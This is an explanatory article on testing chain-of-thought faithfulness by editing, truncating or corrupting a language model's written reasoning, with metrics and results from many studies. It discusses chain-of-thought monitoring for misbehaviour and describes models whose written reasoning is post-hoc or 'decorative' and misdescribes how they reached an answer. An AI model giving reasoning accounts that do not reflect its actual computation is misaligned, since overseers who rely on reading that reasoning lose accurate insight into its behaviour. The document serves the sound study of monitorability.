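# Editing a model's chain of thought: what a changed or unchanged answer shows about its hidden reasoning

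## What is being tested when a model's reasoning is edited

A chain of thought (CoT) is the reasoning text that a large language model writes before its final answer. Models tend to solve multi-step problems more accurately when they write this text, and people can inspect it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, proposes monitoring the text for signs that a model intends to misbehave. How useful this monitoring is depends on how the text relates to the computation that produced the answer. Researchers often investigate this relation by altering the text and checking whether the answer changes.

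Asked "What is the official currency of the country where Angkor Wat stands?", a model might write two steps, "Angkor Wat is in Cambodia" and "Cambodia uses the riel", and then answer "riel". A researcher can delete the first step, or change "Cambodia" to "Thailand" in it, and have the model answer again. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran both kinds of test in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cutting the reasoning short or adding a mistake to it.

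Suppose the researcher writes "Angkor Wat is in Thailand", removes everything after it and lets the model continue. The model may write "Thailand uses the baht" and answer "baht", which follows from the altered text. It may write that Angkor Wat is in Cambodia and answer "riel", so that the correction is visible. Or it may answer "riel" without mentioning the error, in which case the written reasoning does not show where the answer came from.

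Deletion needs care because it can leave the answer in the remaining text. Deleting only the Angkor Wat step leaves "Cambodia uses the riel", and the model can copy "riel" without working out where the temple is. Deleting both steps prevents this, but the model could still work out the answer from the question and what it learned in training.

### What an edit changes and what it leaves alone

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a type of neural network that operates on tokens (words or pieces of words). The network is a stack of layers containing parameters, which are numbers set during training. These parameters store whatever the model has retained from training, such as facts about Cambodia. The context is the sequence of tokens available to the model at a given moment: the instructions, the question and any text it has already written. To produce the next token, the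 network converts each token in the context into a list of numbers and passes these lists through the layers, where each position can also draw on earlier positions. The intermediate lists are called hidden activations, or hidden states. After the last layer, the network computes a probability for every possible next token. A sampling procedure picks one and adds it to the context, and the process repeats.

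One pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many inference steps it can perform in sequence. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a pass as a circuit of constant depth, which a longer input makes wider but never deeper. The model can gain further depth only by writing a token and taking it back in as input. The written chain therefore works as a kind of memory between passes. *Supervised Chain of Thought* (2024) points out that this memory is limited, because a token carries only part of the information in the hidden state that produced it.

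The models evidently need this memory on hard problems. When He and colleagues erased the whole chain, the accuracy of openly available reasoning models on the competition mathematics of MATH-500 and AIME fell by between 0.52 and 0.82, on a scale from 0 to 1. The currency question, by contrast, takes only two lookups. The theorems in *Ceiling of a Task* concern tasks whose inputs grow long, so they do not rule out a network with dozens of layers performing both lookups in a single pass.

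An edit to the reasoning changes tokens in the context and nothing else. The model processes the altered context afresh, so its activations now reflect the new text, but the parameters are exactly what they were. The question also stays in place. In the prompt that Lanham and colleagues used, the question and the answer choices come first, the reasoning follows, and a request for the single most likely answer closes the sequence. The researchers replaced only the reasoning. *Unveiling and Causalizing CoT* (2025) gives the general form, which, leaving out the instructions, comes to this: the model draws its answer *A* from

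p(*A* | *Q*, *C*),

where *Q* is the question and *C* the chain of thought. After an edit the model draws from p(*A* | *Q*, *C*′). Since *Q* appears in both expressions, a model that has lost the sentence "Angkor Wat is in Cambodia" still has the words "Angkor Wat" to work from.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Researchers hope to measure faithfulness with such edits. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people.

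The two steps about Cambodia are entirely plausible, since both are true and "riel" follows from them. But they would be unfaithful if the model had produced "riel" from a direct association between Angkor Wat and the riel, learned from travel writing, without using the country at all. Conversely, if a model's parameters place the temple in Thailand, and it writes that and answers "baht", its explanation could still be faithful even though its answer is wrong.

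Reading the explanation carefully therefore doesn't test whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation measures only its plausibility, because people who could tell whether it matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and not need the explanation. To illustrate the danger, they describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but unfaithful account of the reasons for it. They also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies, so it will differ from the underlying process somewhere, and they call for degrees of faithfulness that vary with the model, the task and the input.

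Editing a chain of thought resembles older methods that Jacovi and Goldberg survey. Some explanations of a model's decision are heat-maps that mark the input words that supposedly mattered most. Researchers checked these maps by erasing the marked words, expecting the decision to change. Editing a chain of thought applies much the same logic to text that the model wrote itself, but with the added complication that the question the model was answering remains available after the edit.

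### Two routes from the question to the answer

Two causal diagrams could describe how the model reaches its answer. In the first, one arrow runs from the question to the reasoning and another from the reasoning to the answer. The question then affects the answer only through the written steps, so changing "Cambodia" to "Thailand" in those steps should change the answer from "riel" to "baht". The second diagram adds an arrow directly from the question to the answer, so the model can reach "riel" whatever the steps contain. The order of the text does not settle which diagram is right because, as Lanham and colleagues note, reasoning that is sampled before the answer does not necessarily cause it.

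In a transformer, every token can depend on all the tokens before it, so the direct arrow is open by default, and a given model on a given task might use any subset of the arrows. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, tested which arrows are present. To test the arrow from the reasoning, they put random digits into the steps of mathematical problems and negated some of the assertions in logical ones. To test the arrow from the instruction, they reworded it or added a hint endorsing a wrong answer. They counted an arrow as present if the intervention changed accuracy by a statistically significant amount. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, extended the work to reasoning models, which write a long stretch of exploratory thinking before their explicit steps. Between them, the two studies found instances of all four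 possible structures.

| Structure | Instruction affects answer | Reasoning affects answer | Instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | no | yes | GPT-3.5-Turbo on school word problems |
| Common cause | yes | no | GPT-3.5-Turbo on addition |
| Full connection | yes | yes | GPT-3.5-Turbo on multiplication |
| Isolation | no | no | GPT-4 on school word problems |

Random digits in the reasoning lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on the word problems from 0.742 to 0.018. On addition, they lowered it only from 0.782 to 0.764, while a wrong hint in the instruction lowered it to 0.228. Bao and colleagues interpret the addition result as the model explaining rather than reasoning, with its answer coming from something other than the written steps.

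GPT-4's results on the word problems are perhaps the most instructive. Fu and colleagues found that randomised reasoning lowered its accuracy only from 0.946 to 0.932, and that the wrong hint did not lower it. By their criterion, neither the instruction nor the reasoning affects the answer. But a model that is right 93 per cent of the time is not guessing, so it must have used the problem itself or parts of the reasoning that the randomisation left intact. What Bao, Fu and their colleagues call the instruction is essentially the wording around the problem, and their experiments never remove the problem. A missing arrow from the instruction therefore shows that this wording does not affect the answer, but leaves open whether the model gets the answer directly from the problem. For the currency question, the corresponding experiment would add "I think the answer is the baht" to the prompt and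 keep "Angkor Wat" in it.

Fu and colleagues also report that models trained by reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check come closer to the causal chain, whereas distilled models, which learn by imitating another model's output, do not. On addition, randomising the steps cut the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, their main example of reinforcement learning, from 0.996 to 0.278, but barely changed GPT-4's. However, the label "causal chain" also covers small effects. On a set of logic examination questions, R1's accuracy fell only from 0.807 to 0.740, and the case still counts as a causal chain because the drop is statistically significant.

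Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* that editing tests are valid only if the input has no direct causal link to the prediction that bypasses the explanation. They cite findings by Bao and colleagues as evidence that models seldom meet this condition.

The direct arrow can include latent reasoning, which is intermediate inference that a model carries out in its hidden activations without writing it down. For instance, the network might arrive at Cambodia in its middle layers and at the riel in later ones. Korbak and colleagues allow that even on hard tasks, where some of the reasoning has to pass through the text, other relevant reasoning may remain latent.

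The clearest sign that a model can reach an answer without written reasoning is its direct answer, the one it gives when it has no opportunity to write out reasoning first (researchers often call this condition "no-CoT"). If the direct answer to the currency question is "riel", the model can reach that answer without writing out the two steps. The direct answer alone doesn't show whether the model relied on the steps when it did write them out.

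### Self-consistency and the two kinds of faithfulness

The word "self-consistency" has two largely unrelated uses in this literature. In Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, it names a method for getting better answers. The model generates many reasoning paths for the same question, none of which are edited, and the most frequent final answer is used. With 40 paths per question, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on school word problems from 56.5 to 74.4 per cent.

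In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, Mehta (2026) used both majority voting and a faithfulness measure, which helps to distinguish the two. The measure compares each reasoning path's final answer with the direct answer and counts a difference as a sign of faithfulness. On 100 word problems, voting over five paths raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 78 to 90 per cent, while its faithfulness score changed little, from 0.540 to 0.510. Claude Opus 4.5's faithfulness score rose from 0.270 to 0.891. Voting probably does not explain this rise, since the measure scores every path separately and its average should not depend on the number of paths. The study is small, and this result in particular needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

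Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that editing tests measure only self-consistency, which is agreement among a model's own outputs. They compare it to keeping one's story straight. In a corruption test, which removes or falsifies reasoning steps, the self-consistent answer is the one that follows the edit. After "Angkor Wat is in Thailand", that answer is "baht". "Riel" is inconsistent with the edited text, even though it is correct and is the answer the model gave before.

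Tests that corrupt a model's reasoning count an unchanged answer against the model, even though a stable answer may sound consistent. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) states this rule formally for a test that replaces the entire chain with three dots, with a changed answer scoring 1, for faithful, and an unchanged answer scoring 0. GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, gives nearly the same answers whatever the edit. On one set of problems about whether one sentence follows from another, Parcalabescu and Frank found that it scored 0 per cent when they truncated the reasoning, added mistakes to it or replaced it with filler. It scored 100 per cent when they paraphrased the reasoning, because that test counts a stable answer in the model's favour. They remark that GPT-2's fixed answers make it appear self-consistent, which is true on the paraphrasing test but not on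 the corruption tests.

Tutek and colleagues similarly divide faithfulness into two kinds. Contextual faithfulness means that the answer depends on the reasoning text in the context. Parametric faithfulness means that the written reasoning corresponds to the knowledge and computation in the model's parameters. They equate self-consistency under edited reasoning with contextual faithfulness, and argue that measuring parametric faithfulness requires changing the parameters. They do this through unlearning, which is further training that makes a chosen step less likely.

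A chain of thought can have either kind of faithfulness without the other. A model might identify Cambodia internally, retrieve the riel, and write down exactly those steps. If an experimenter then changes Cambodia to Thailand in the written reasoning, the model may repeat the same internal computation from the words "Angkor Wat" in the question and still answer "riel". A corruption test would show a lack of contextual faithfulness, even though the original steps described the computation correctly. Another model might answer "baht" because the erroneous context overrides what its parameters contain, a possibility that Tutek and colleagues raise. That answer depends on the text, as contextual faithfulness requires, but it does not show how the model arrived at "riel" before the edit.

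## How the editing tests are run and scored

Lanham and colleagues built four tests because written reasoning can fail to explain an answer in more than one way. Two test for post-hoc reasoning, which a model writes when its conclusion is already settled. The third tests for computation the model performs while writing but doesn't express in words, and the fourth for information hidden in the phrasing. Each test can rule out one kind of failure, but the researchers did not claim that any single test establishes faithfulness.

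"Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" tested a 175-billion-parameter dialogue assistant trained on human feedback. For each question in eight multiple-choice tasks, the researchers sampled 100 chains of thought and split each chain into sentences, treating each sentence as a step. The chains averaged four sentences.

### Four edits to a chain of thought

| Test | Edit | Does the model write on before answering? | Result that favours faithfulness |
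|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Cut everything after a chosen sentence | No | The answer changes |
| Inserted mistake | Falsify one sentence and cut everything after it | Yes | The answer changes |
| Filler tokens | Replace the whole chain with dots | No | Accuracy does not rise |
| Paraphrase | Reword the opening sentences and cut everything after them | Yes | Accuracy stays the same |

Suppose a model answers the currency question with this chain: "Angkor Wat is near Siem Reap. Siem Reap is in Cambodia. Cambodia's official currency is the riel. So the answer is the riel." In the truncation test, which Lanham and colleagues call early answering, the researchers give the model none of the chain, then the first sentence, then the first two, and so on, and ask for an immediate answer each time. If the model already answers "riel" after the first sentence, the other three probably had no effect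 on the answer.

In the inserted-mistake test, a second model rewrites one sentence of the chain of thought to contain an error, such as "Siem Reap is in Thailand". The original model then continues the chain from the error and gives its answer. Lanham and colleagues estimate that at least 80 per cent of the inserted mistakes were plausible. Some of the others may have given the model no real reason to change its answer.

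Multiple-choice options can also hide the effect of an edit. In one example from Lanham and colleagues, 30 per cent of a population own a television, 24 per cent of those owners have at least four, and the question asks what share of the population has at least four. The correct option is 7.2 per cent. After the researchers changed 24 to 20 in the reasoning, the model calculated 6 per cent, which was not an option, and chose 4.67 per cent. The researchers observe that the model often picks the option nearest to its result in such cases, but 7.2 is slightly nearer to 6 than 4.67 is. If the model had picked 7.2, it would have followed the error and still given its original answer, and the researchers would have counted the case as one where the reasoning made no difference.

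The filler test measures whether extra computation helps the model without any written reasoning. Filler tokens, such as a row of dots, give the model extra passes through its network. Lanham and colleagues varied the number of filler tokens from zero to the length of the longest chain they had collected for the question. They scored this test by accuracy rather than by whether individual answers changed. Accuracy did not rise, and on two tasks it fell slightly, perhaps because the model had seen little text of this kind in training.

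For the paraphrase test, a model that cannot see the question rewords one or more sentences at the start of the chain of thought. Hiding the question removes any incentive to improve the answer while rewording. The original model then completes the chain. Lanham and colleagues reworded only the opening because the last sentences almost always state the answer, so paraphrasing the whole chain would give the model the answer. Accuracy after paraphrasing closely matched the original on almost all tasks, so they concluded that the gains from reasoning were unlikely to come from a code hidden in the phrasing.

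When a model continues its reasoning after an edit, sampling alone can change its answer. Lanham and colleagues allowed for this in the paraphrase test by plotting how often two independently sampled chains agree. They did not subtract a comparable baseline from the scores for inserted mistakes, so sampling noise could explain part of why those scores are higher than the truncation scores on every task.

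### The area over the curve

To summarise the truncation results in one number, Lanham and colleagues plot the share of answers that match the full-chain answer against the share of the chain that the model received. The area between this curve and the line at 100 per cent is their score, the area over the curve (AOC). A model that gives the same answer however much of the chain it receives scores 0. A higher score means that the answer depended on more of the text.

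Take 100 four-sentence chains like the one about the riel, with invented results:

| Sentences kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that match | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Distance from full agreement | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Each sentence covers a quarter of the horizontal axis. With straight lines between the points, the area over each quarter is 0.25 times the average of the two distances at its ends:

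AOC = 0.25 × (0.55 + 0.35 + 0.10 + 0.00) = 0.25.

The researchers compute a separate curve for each chain length, then average the curves, weighting each by the share of chains with that length. If 70 per cent of the chains had four sentences and scored 0.25, and 30 per cent had three and scored 0.15, the task's score would be 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.22.

The score also depends on how much the model writes after its answer has settled. If every chain in the example ended with four more sentences repeating "riel", the same curve would fill only half the axis and the AOC would drop to 0.125, even though the model relied on the first three sentences as much as before. Comparisons between terse and wordy models therefore need some caution.

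### What the 2023 tests found

| Task | AOC, truncation | AOC, mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 | 63 |
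| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 | 90 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

On AQuA the chain of thought changed the final answer more than 60 per cent of the time, against less than 10 per cent on each of the last three tasks. AOC is only loosely related to how much reasoning improves accuracy. LogiQA has the second-highest AOC, although reasoning raised accuracy there by just one point. AOC is more closely related to the model's accuracy without reasoning. Except on TruthfulQA, the higher that accuracy was, the less truncation mattered. Lanham and colleagues suggest that the model relied on its chain of thought on AQuA and LogiQA because it could not do these tasks well without it.

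The researchers found a similar pattern across models of different sizes. To save computation, they measured only how often a model's answer differed with and without a chain of thought, which is equivalent to truncating the whole chain. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. On addition problems, where the researchers could set the difficulty, larger models depended less on the chain of thought, and all models depended less on it when the sums were easier.

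In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) repeated the size experiment on three families of openly available models. They noticed that weak models often choose the same letter whatever the question, which can make it look as though their reasoning has no effect on the answer. To correct for this, they divided the share of unchanged answers by the share of questions on which a model picks the same letter after the options are reordered. The correction removed most of the small models' apparent unfaithfulness, but the larger Llama 2 models still depended less on their reasoning than the smaller ones. It also raised the proportion of variance that the score shares with accuracy (R²) from 0.025 to 0.74. Bentham and colleagues doubt that a measure so close to accuracy is very informative about faithfulness.

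These results describe models from 2023 and earlier, whose chains ran to a few sentences. The methods have lasted better than the numbers.

### Scoring by probability

An answer either changes or stays the same, so counting changes misses cases where an edit makes the model less sure of an answer that it still gives. *LIFT* (2025) therefore scores truncation by the fall in the log-probability of the original answer *a*. For a question *q* and reasoning steps *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, the score of step *i* is

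log p(*a* | *q*, *r*₁, …, *r*ₙ) − log p(*a* | *q*, *r*₁, …, *r*ᵢ₋₁).

The second term leaves out step *i* and all later steps, so the score applies to that whole stretch of reasoning, not to one sentence. According to *LIFT*, an advantage of cutting is that the model never has to continue from an unnatural or inconsistent sentence that an experimenter inserted.

Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, turned three of the 2023 ideas into probability scores. For the score they call Necessity, they instruct the model not to think and record the probability *p*₀ that it still gives to its original answer. If *p* is the probability of that answer after the full chain, then

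Necessity = (log *p* − log *p*₀) / −(log *p* + log *p*₀).

The score is near 0 when the model is equally sure of its answer with or without the chain, and approaches 1 as *p*₀, the answer's probability without the chain, approaches zero. If removing the chain lowers the answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.1, the score is 0.91. A fall from 0.999 to 0.99 still gives 0.82, although the model would almost never answer differently, so a high score can reflect a tiny loss of confidence. Liu and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing each set of scores with that of a healthy baseline model, and they check the method on models they trained to reason badly in known ways.

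Liu and colleagues' counterpart to the filler test, Substantivity, uses the same formula but replaces the chain with one of equal length from an unrelated task. A question about a pattern of binary digits might get a calculation about calendar dates, which looks more like ordinary reasoning than a row of dots does. Their paraphrase score has the opposite sign, so 0 means the wording does not matter and values near −1 mean that rewording made the answer much less likely. They also cite work in which models learned to perform as well with dots in place of reasoning, so the 2023 filler result does not hold for every model.

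### Deleting one sentence at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When AI Shows Its Work, Is It Actually Working?*, use a test that works on any commercial model that takes text and returns text, without access to its answer probabilities or parameters. The test costs one or two dollars per model for each task. The study's latest version covers 16 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6-R and DeepSeek-V3.2, and six tasks: sentiment, school mathematics, news topics, medicine, common sense and school science.

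Basu and Chakraborty split an ordinary chain of thought into sentences. They delete each sentence in turn, show the model the question with the remaining sentences, and record whether the answer changes. Necessity is the share of sentences whose deletion changes the answer (Liu and colleagues use the same name for a different score). They then show the model the question with each sentence alone, and sufficiency is the share of sentences that produce the original answer. They also shuffle the sentences three times to see whether the order matters. A chain of *n* sentences therefore takes 2*n* + 3 queries.

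They combine the first two measures into what they call Step-Level Reasoning Capacity:

SLRC = necessity × (1 − sufficiency).

Suppose a chain of thought has six sentences. If deleting either of two sentences changes the answer, and one sentence is enough by itself to produce the answer, the score is 2/6 × 5/6 ≈ 0.28. The score reaches 1 only if deleting any one sentence changes the answer and no single sentence is enough to produce the original answer.

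| Model | Sentiment: necessity (%) | Sentiment: sufficiency (%) | Mathematics: necessity (%) | Mathematics: sufficiency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 98.2 | 8.8 | 80.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 14.8 | 91.4 | 4.8 | 88.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8 | 96.7 | 3.6 | 93.4 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5 | 79.5 | 1.4 | 90.9 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1 | 60.7 | 28.4 | 70.5 |

Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning "decorative" when necessity is at most 30 per cent and sufficiency exceeds 50 per cent. By this rule, most of their models produce decorative reasoning on most tasks. Claude Opus 4.6-R, for example, answered 93 per cent of the medical questions correctly, and deleting a sentence changed its answer only 1.7 per cent of the time. On mathematics, six small models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters averaged 55 per cent necessity. When the researchers removed a subtraction from one model's reasoning,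 the model multiplied the wrong number and answered $32 instead of $18. The small models' results agree with the 2023 finding that weaker models rely more on their written reasoning.

The deletions don't establish that the steps are "decorative", since the model may find the missing content elsewhere. For example, the text may contain several independent routes to the answer. Basu and Chakraborty argue that with *k* routes, deleting a step disrupts at most one in *k*, so GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1 per cent on sentiment would imply a thousand routes, which is absurd. But two routes would be enough if each could produce the answer alone, because deleting a step from one would leave the other intact and necessity would be zero.

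The sufficiency score also has a weakness, because the prompt tells the model to rely only on the sentence shown but still includes the film review whose sentiment the model has to judge. DeepSeek-V3.2 is about as accurate on these reviews without reasoning as with it, so the review alone would produce a sufficiency near 97 per cent.

A few models have very high necessity, which Basu and Chakraborty attribute to reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o4-mini reached 88 per cent on both sentiment and mathematics, and DeepSeek-R1-32B reached 40 per cent on sentiment and 91 per cent on mathematics. DeepSeek-R1-32B fits their explanation poorly, because the version they tested is distilled, meaning it was trained by imitation. The o4-mini figures are also open to doubt, because its SLRC of 0.87 on sentiment implies a sufficiency of at most about 2 per cent, whereas random guessing between the two possible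 answers would match the original half the time.

Failed replies could produce such numbers. *Same question, different history* (2026), an audit of language models on an unrelated subject, found that GLM-5.1 returned a complete answer in about 23 per cent of cases under a fixed output limit, because it used up the limit while deliberating. With deliberation switched off, the figure rose to about 95 per cent. Counting an empty reply as a changed answer raises necessity and lowers sufficiency. This explanation is untested for o4-mini, but Basu and Chakraborty found a comparable fault in their own software, which had mistaken passing mentions of the word "world" for the model's answer on the news task. Fixing it cut Claude's necessity from 73 to 3.5 per cent and raised its accuracy from 27 to 86 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on the same task, with 76 per cent necessity and 36 per cent accuracy,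 resemble Claude's before the fix.

### How the design of an edit changes the score

Deleting one sentence and deleting the whole chain can give nearly opposite results. On mathematics, Kimi-K2.5 has a necessity of 1.4 per cent, but its accuracy was 94 points higher with a chain of thought than without one. Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning "scaffolding" when it raises accuracy by more than 20 points although few single sentences matter. The size of Kimi's gain is hard to reconcile with its sufficiency score, though. Its accuracy was 95.6 per cent with reasoning, and so about 2 per cent without it, yet a single sentence from the chain restored the answer 91 per cent of the time. Kimi may have worked the problem out afresh when replying to the one-sentence prompts, or many of its direct answers may have failed for technical reasons. The results of He and colleagues on competition mathematics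 are better evidence that a chain can matter as a whole.

The result of an edit depends just as much on what happens to the later sentences. In one of Basu and Chakraborty's problems, ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and their owner eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. Claude wrote "16 eggs − 3 breakfast − 4 muffins = 9 remaining" and then "9 × $2 = $18". Deleting the first sentence leaves $18 in the text for the model to copy. Basu and Chakraborty discard sentences of fewer than 15 characters but describe no rule for discarding one that states the answer, and the last step of their medical example includes "Answer: B". Lanham and colleagues avoided this problem in 2023 by removing everything after the edit.

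Other recent designs also change what follows the edited step. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts one step and removes all the steps after it. In the duck problem, the model might then be given "16 − 3 − 4 = 11" with no later steps, so it could not copy $18 from the text. *Project Ariadne* (2026), which audits AI agents, replaces one step with a contradictory one and has the agent generate the remaining steps again. The agent can then carry the error forward or correct it in writing. In this design, a changed answer reflects both the edited step and everything the agent wrote because of it.

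The steps that appear important depend on when the model is asked for its answer. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) compared asking for an immediate answer with letting the model continue reasoning. Both procedures used the same 20 solutions to difficult mathematics problems, written by a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model and averaging 144 sentences each. To test immediate answers, the researchers interrupted the model before and after each sentence, forced an answer 100 times at each point, and measured how far the distribution of answers had moved. Calculations moved the distribution most.

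In the second procedure, the researchers let the model finish its reasoning 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from just before it. From the second set, they kept only the runs in which the model wrote a sentence with a different meaning at that point. By this measure, the most influential sentences were those that set out a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step. One of their problems is to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. Five digits at four bits each would give 20, but the first 6 is 110 in binary, so the correct answer is 19. An answer forced immediately after a sentence such as "Let me check the leading digit" would probably still be 20, because the sentence contains no result, but the same sentence can lead the model to 19 if it continues reasoning.

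Forcing an answer is also an off-policy edit, which is a drawback because it inserts text that the model would not plausibly have written at that point. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compared forced answers in the DeepSeek-R1 family with probes, small classifiers that predict the model's eventual answer from its hidden activations. Forced answers did better relative to the probes as the models grew larger, and the paper suggests the off-policy prompt as a possible reason. If so, a small model may fail to state an answer that its activations already contain, and truncation will make it look more dependent on the text that was cut off than it is.

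The wording of the request can also matter. In *Decorative Chain-of-Thought*, Saffarini gave eleven models from OpenAI and Anthropic their own reasoning with an error inserted or a step deleted. Each model had to give two separate answers, one that followed from the corrupted reasoning and one that it would reach from scratch. Across 1,320 trials, the faithfulness score was 56.1 per cent. The newest large models scored highest, at 67 to 69 per cent, and the smallest models scored lowest, at 35 to 42 per cent. This reverses the order that Lanham and colleagues found, but the tasks differ. Following a corrupted argument on request depends partly on obeying instructions, and a model can do that well even if it doesn't rely on its written reasoning when nobody asks it to.

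## Why an unchanged answer has several explanations

A model's answer *A* depends on the question *Q*, the reasoning text *C* and the model's parameters, which researchers usually write as θ. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the process in two stages. In slightly different notation, the model draws first its reasoning and then its answer:

*C* from p(*C* | *Q*, θ), then *A* from p(*A* | *Q*, *C*, θ).

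An edit replaces the chain of thought *C* but leaves the question *Q* and the parameters θ unchanged. The model produced the deleted sentence from *Q*, θ and the text it had already written, and all of these are usually still available after the deletion. The deletion then removes only the written copy of the sentence, and the test cannot show directly whether the model needed that copy.

### What can keep the answer the same

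Suppose a model writes: "Angkor Wat appears on Cambodia's flag. So the country is Cambodia. Cambodia's official currency is the riel." If a researcher deletes the last two sentences, asks for an immediate answer and still gets "riel", there are at least four explanations for the unchanged answer.

| Explanation | How it would work here | Was the deleted step part of the original computation? |
|---|---|---|
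| The model never used the step | It associates Angkor Wat directly with the riel | No |
| Other text implies the step | The sentence about the flag still names Cambodia | Possibly |
| The question supplies the step | The question might have read "Angkor Wat, in Cambodia" | Possibly |
| The parameters supply the step | The model looks up the temple's country again | Possibly |

Only the first explanation implies that the written step misdescribed how the model reached its answer. More than one explanation can also apply at once. In the original currency question, the model gets the temple's name from the question and the temple's country from its parameters. In the duck problem, it gets the numbers 16, 3 and 4 from the question, and its ability to subtract comes from its parameters.

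The second explanation could easily apply to reasoning models, because their thinking and their explicit steps can contain the same results. When Fu and colleagues put random content into parts of DeepSeek-R1's thinking, its accuracy fell by at most 1.5 percentage points on any of six tasks, and none of the falls was statistically significant. However, the explicit steps were still in place, and R1 had written them after the original thinking, so they probably contained the results of that thinking. The experiment therefore measures what the thinking adds once the steps exist, but not how much it contributed to the steps themselves.

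A second copy of the correct result doesn't always preserve the answer. In the opposite edit, which randomised R1's explicit steps and left its thinking intact, accuracy on addition fell sharply, although the thinking probably still contained the correct sum in most cases. R1 evidently gave more weight to the text nearest the answer.

### What can change it

When the answer does change, the model may have needed the step. But if the edit inserted an error, the model may instead have followed the error, like the model that answers "baht" because the false text overrides what its parameters contain. Tutek and colleagues cite several studies in which false statements in a prompt overturned answers that models otherwise consistently got right.

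Bao and colleagues also gave models correct reasoning, which they call a golden chain of thought, to test how closely answers follow supplied text. On 500 school word problems, the correct reasoning raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy from 0.742 to 1.000, whereas random digits had lowered it almost to zero. The supplied text therefore determined the answer. However, a worked solution normally ends with the answer, so the model could have scored well by copying the last number, and the result is only weak evidence that it reasoned through the steps.

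Deleting a sentence adds no false text, but it can still make the input unnatural. The reasoning may break off mid-argument or refer to a result that is no longer there, and the model may then answer differently than it otherwise would. Parcalabescu and Frank note that editing tests depend on the quality of the edit and on the model understanding it, and that the tests check neither.

### Three models with the same flip rate

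Suppose a researcher asks three models, X, Y and Z, the same 100 questions about the currency used at different landmarks. Each chain, like the one about Angkor Wat, has an opening remark, a sentence naming the country and a sentence naming the currency. The researcher deletes the second and third sentences and asks for an immediate answer. Each model changes 30 of its 100 answers, a flip rate of 30 per cent.

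Model X finds the country and then the currency, as its text describes. For 70 of the landmarks, it can do both steps in its hidden activations, so it repeats the computation when the text is missing. The other 30 landmarks are obscure, and X can find the currency only if it writes down the country first.

Model Y takes the country from the written text. In 70 of its chains, the opening remark also names the country (for example, "Angkor Wat appears on Cambodia's flag"), and Y reads it from there. In the other 30, no remaining sentence names the country, and Y guesses wrong.

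Model Z never identifies the country. It gives whichever currency appeared most often near the landmark's name in its training text. This association is strong for 70 landmarks, but so weak for the other 30 that shortening the context makes Z give a different currency.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that change | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Source of the 70 unchanged answers | Repeated internal computation | Neighbouring text | Direct association |
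| Reason for the 30 changes | X needed to write the country down | The text no longer names the country | The context looks different |
| Did the deleted steps describe the computation? | Yes | Yes | No |

A little algebra shows how much the flip rate leaves open. Let *u* be the share of questions on which the deleted steps were part of the original computation. Let *r* be the share of those questions on which the model recovers its answer after the deletion. On the remaining questions, where the steps played no part, let *e* be the share of answers that change anyway. The flip rate *F* is then

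*F* = *u*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *u*)*e*.

The flip rate is 0.3 for all three models. For X and Y, *u* = 1 and *r* = 0.7, and for Z, *u* = 0 and *e* = 0.3. When *r* = 0.7 and *e* = 0.3, the flip rate is 0.3 whatever the value of *u*, so a measured rate of 30 per cent is compatible with reasoning that describes the computation any fraction of the time, from never to always. Even all three quantities can't distinguish X from Y, because these two models differ only in where the recovered content comes from. Telling the models apart requires further measurements, such as their direct answers.

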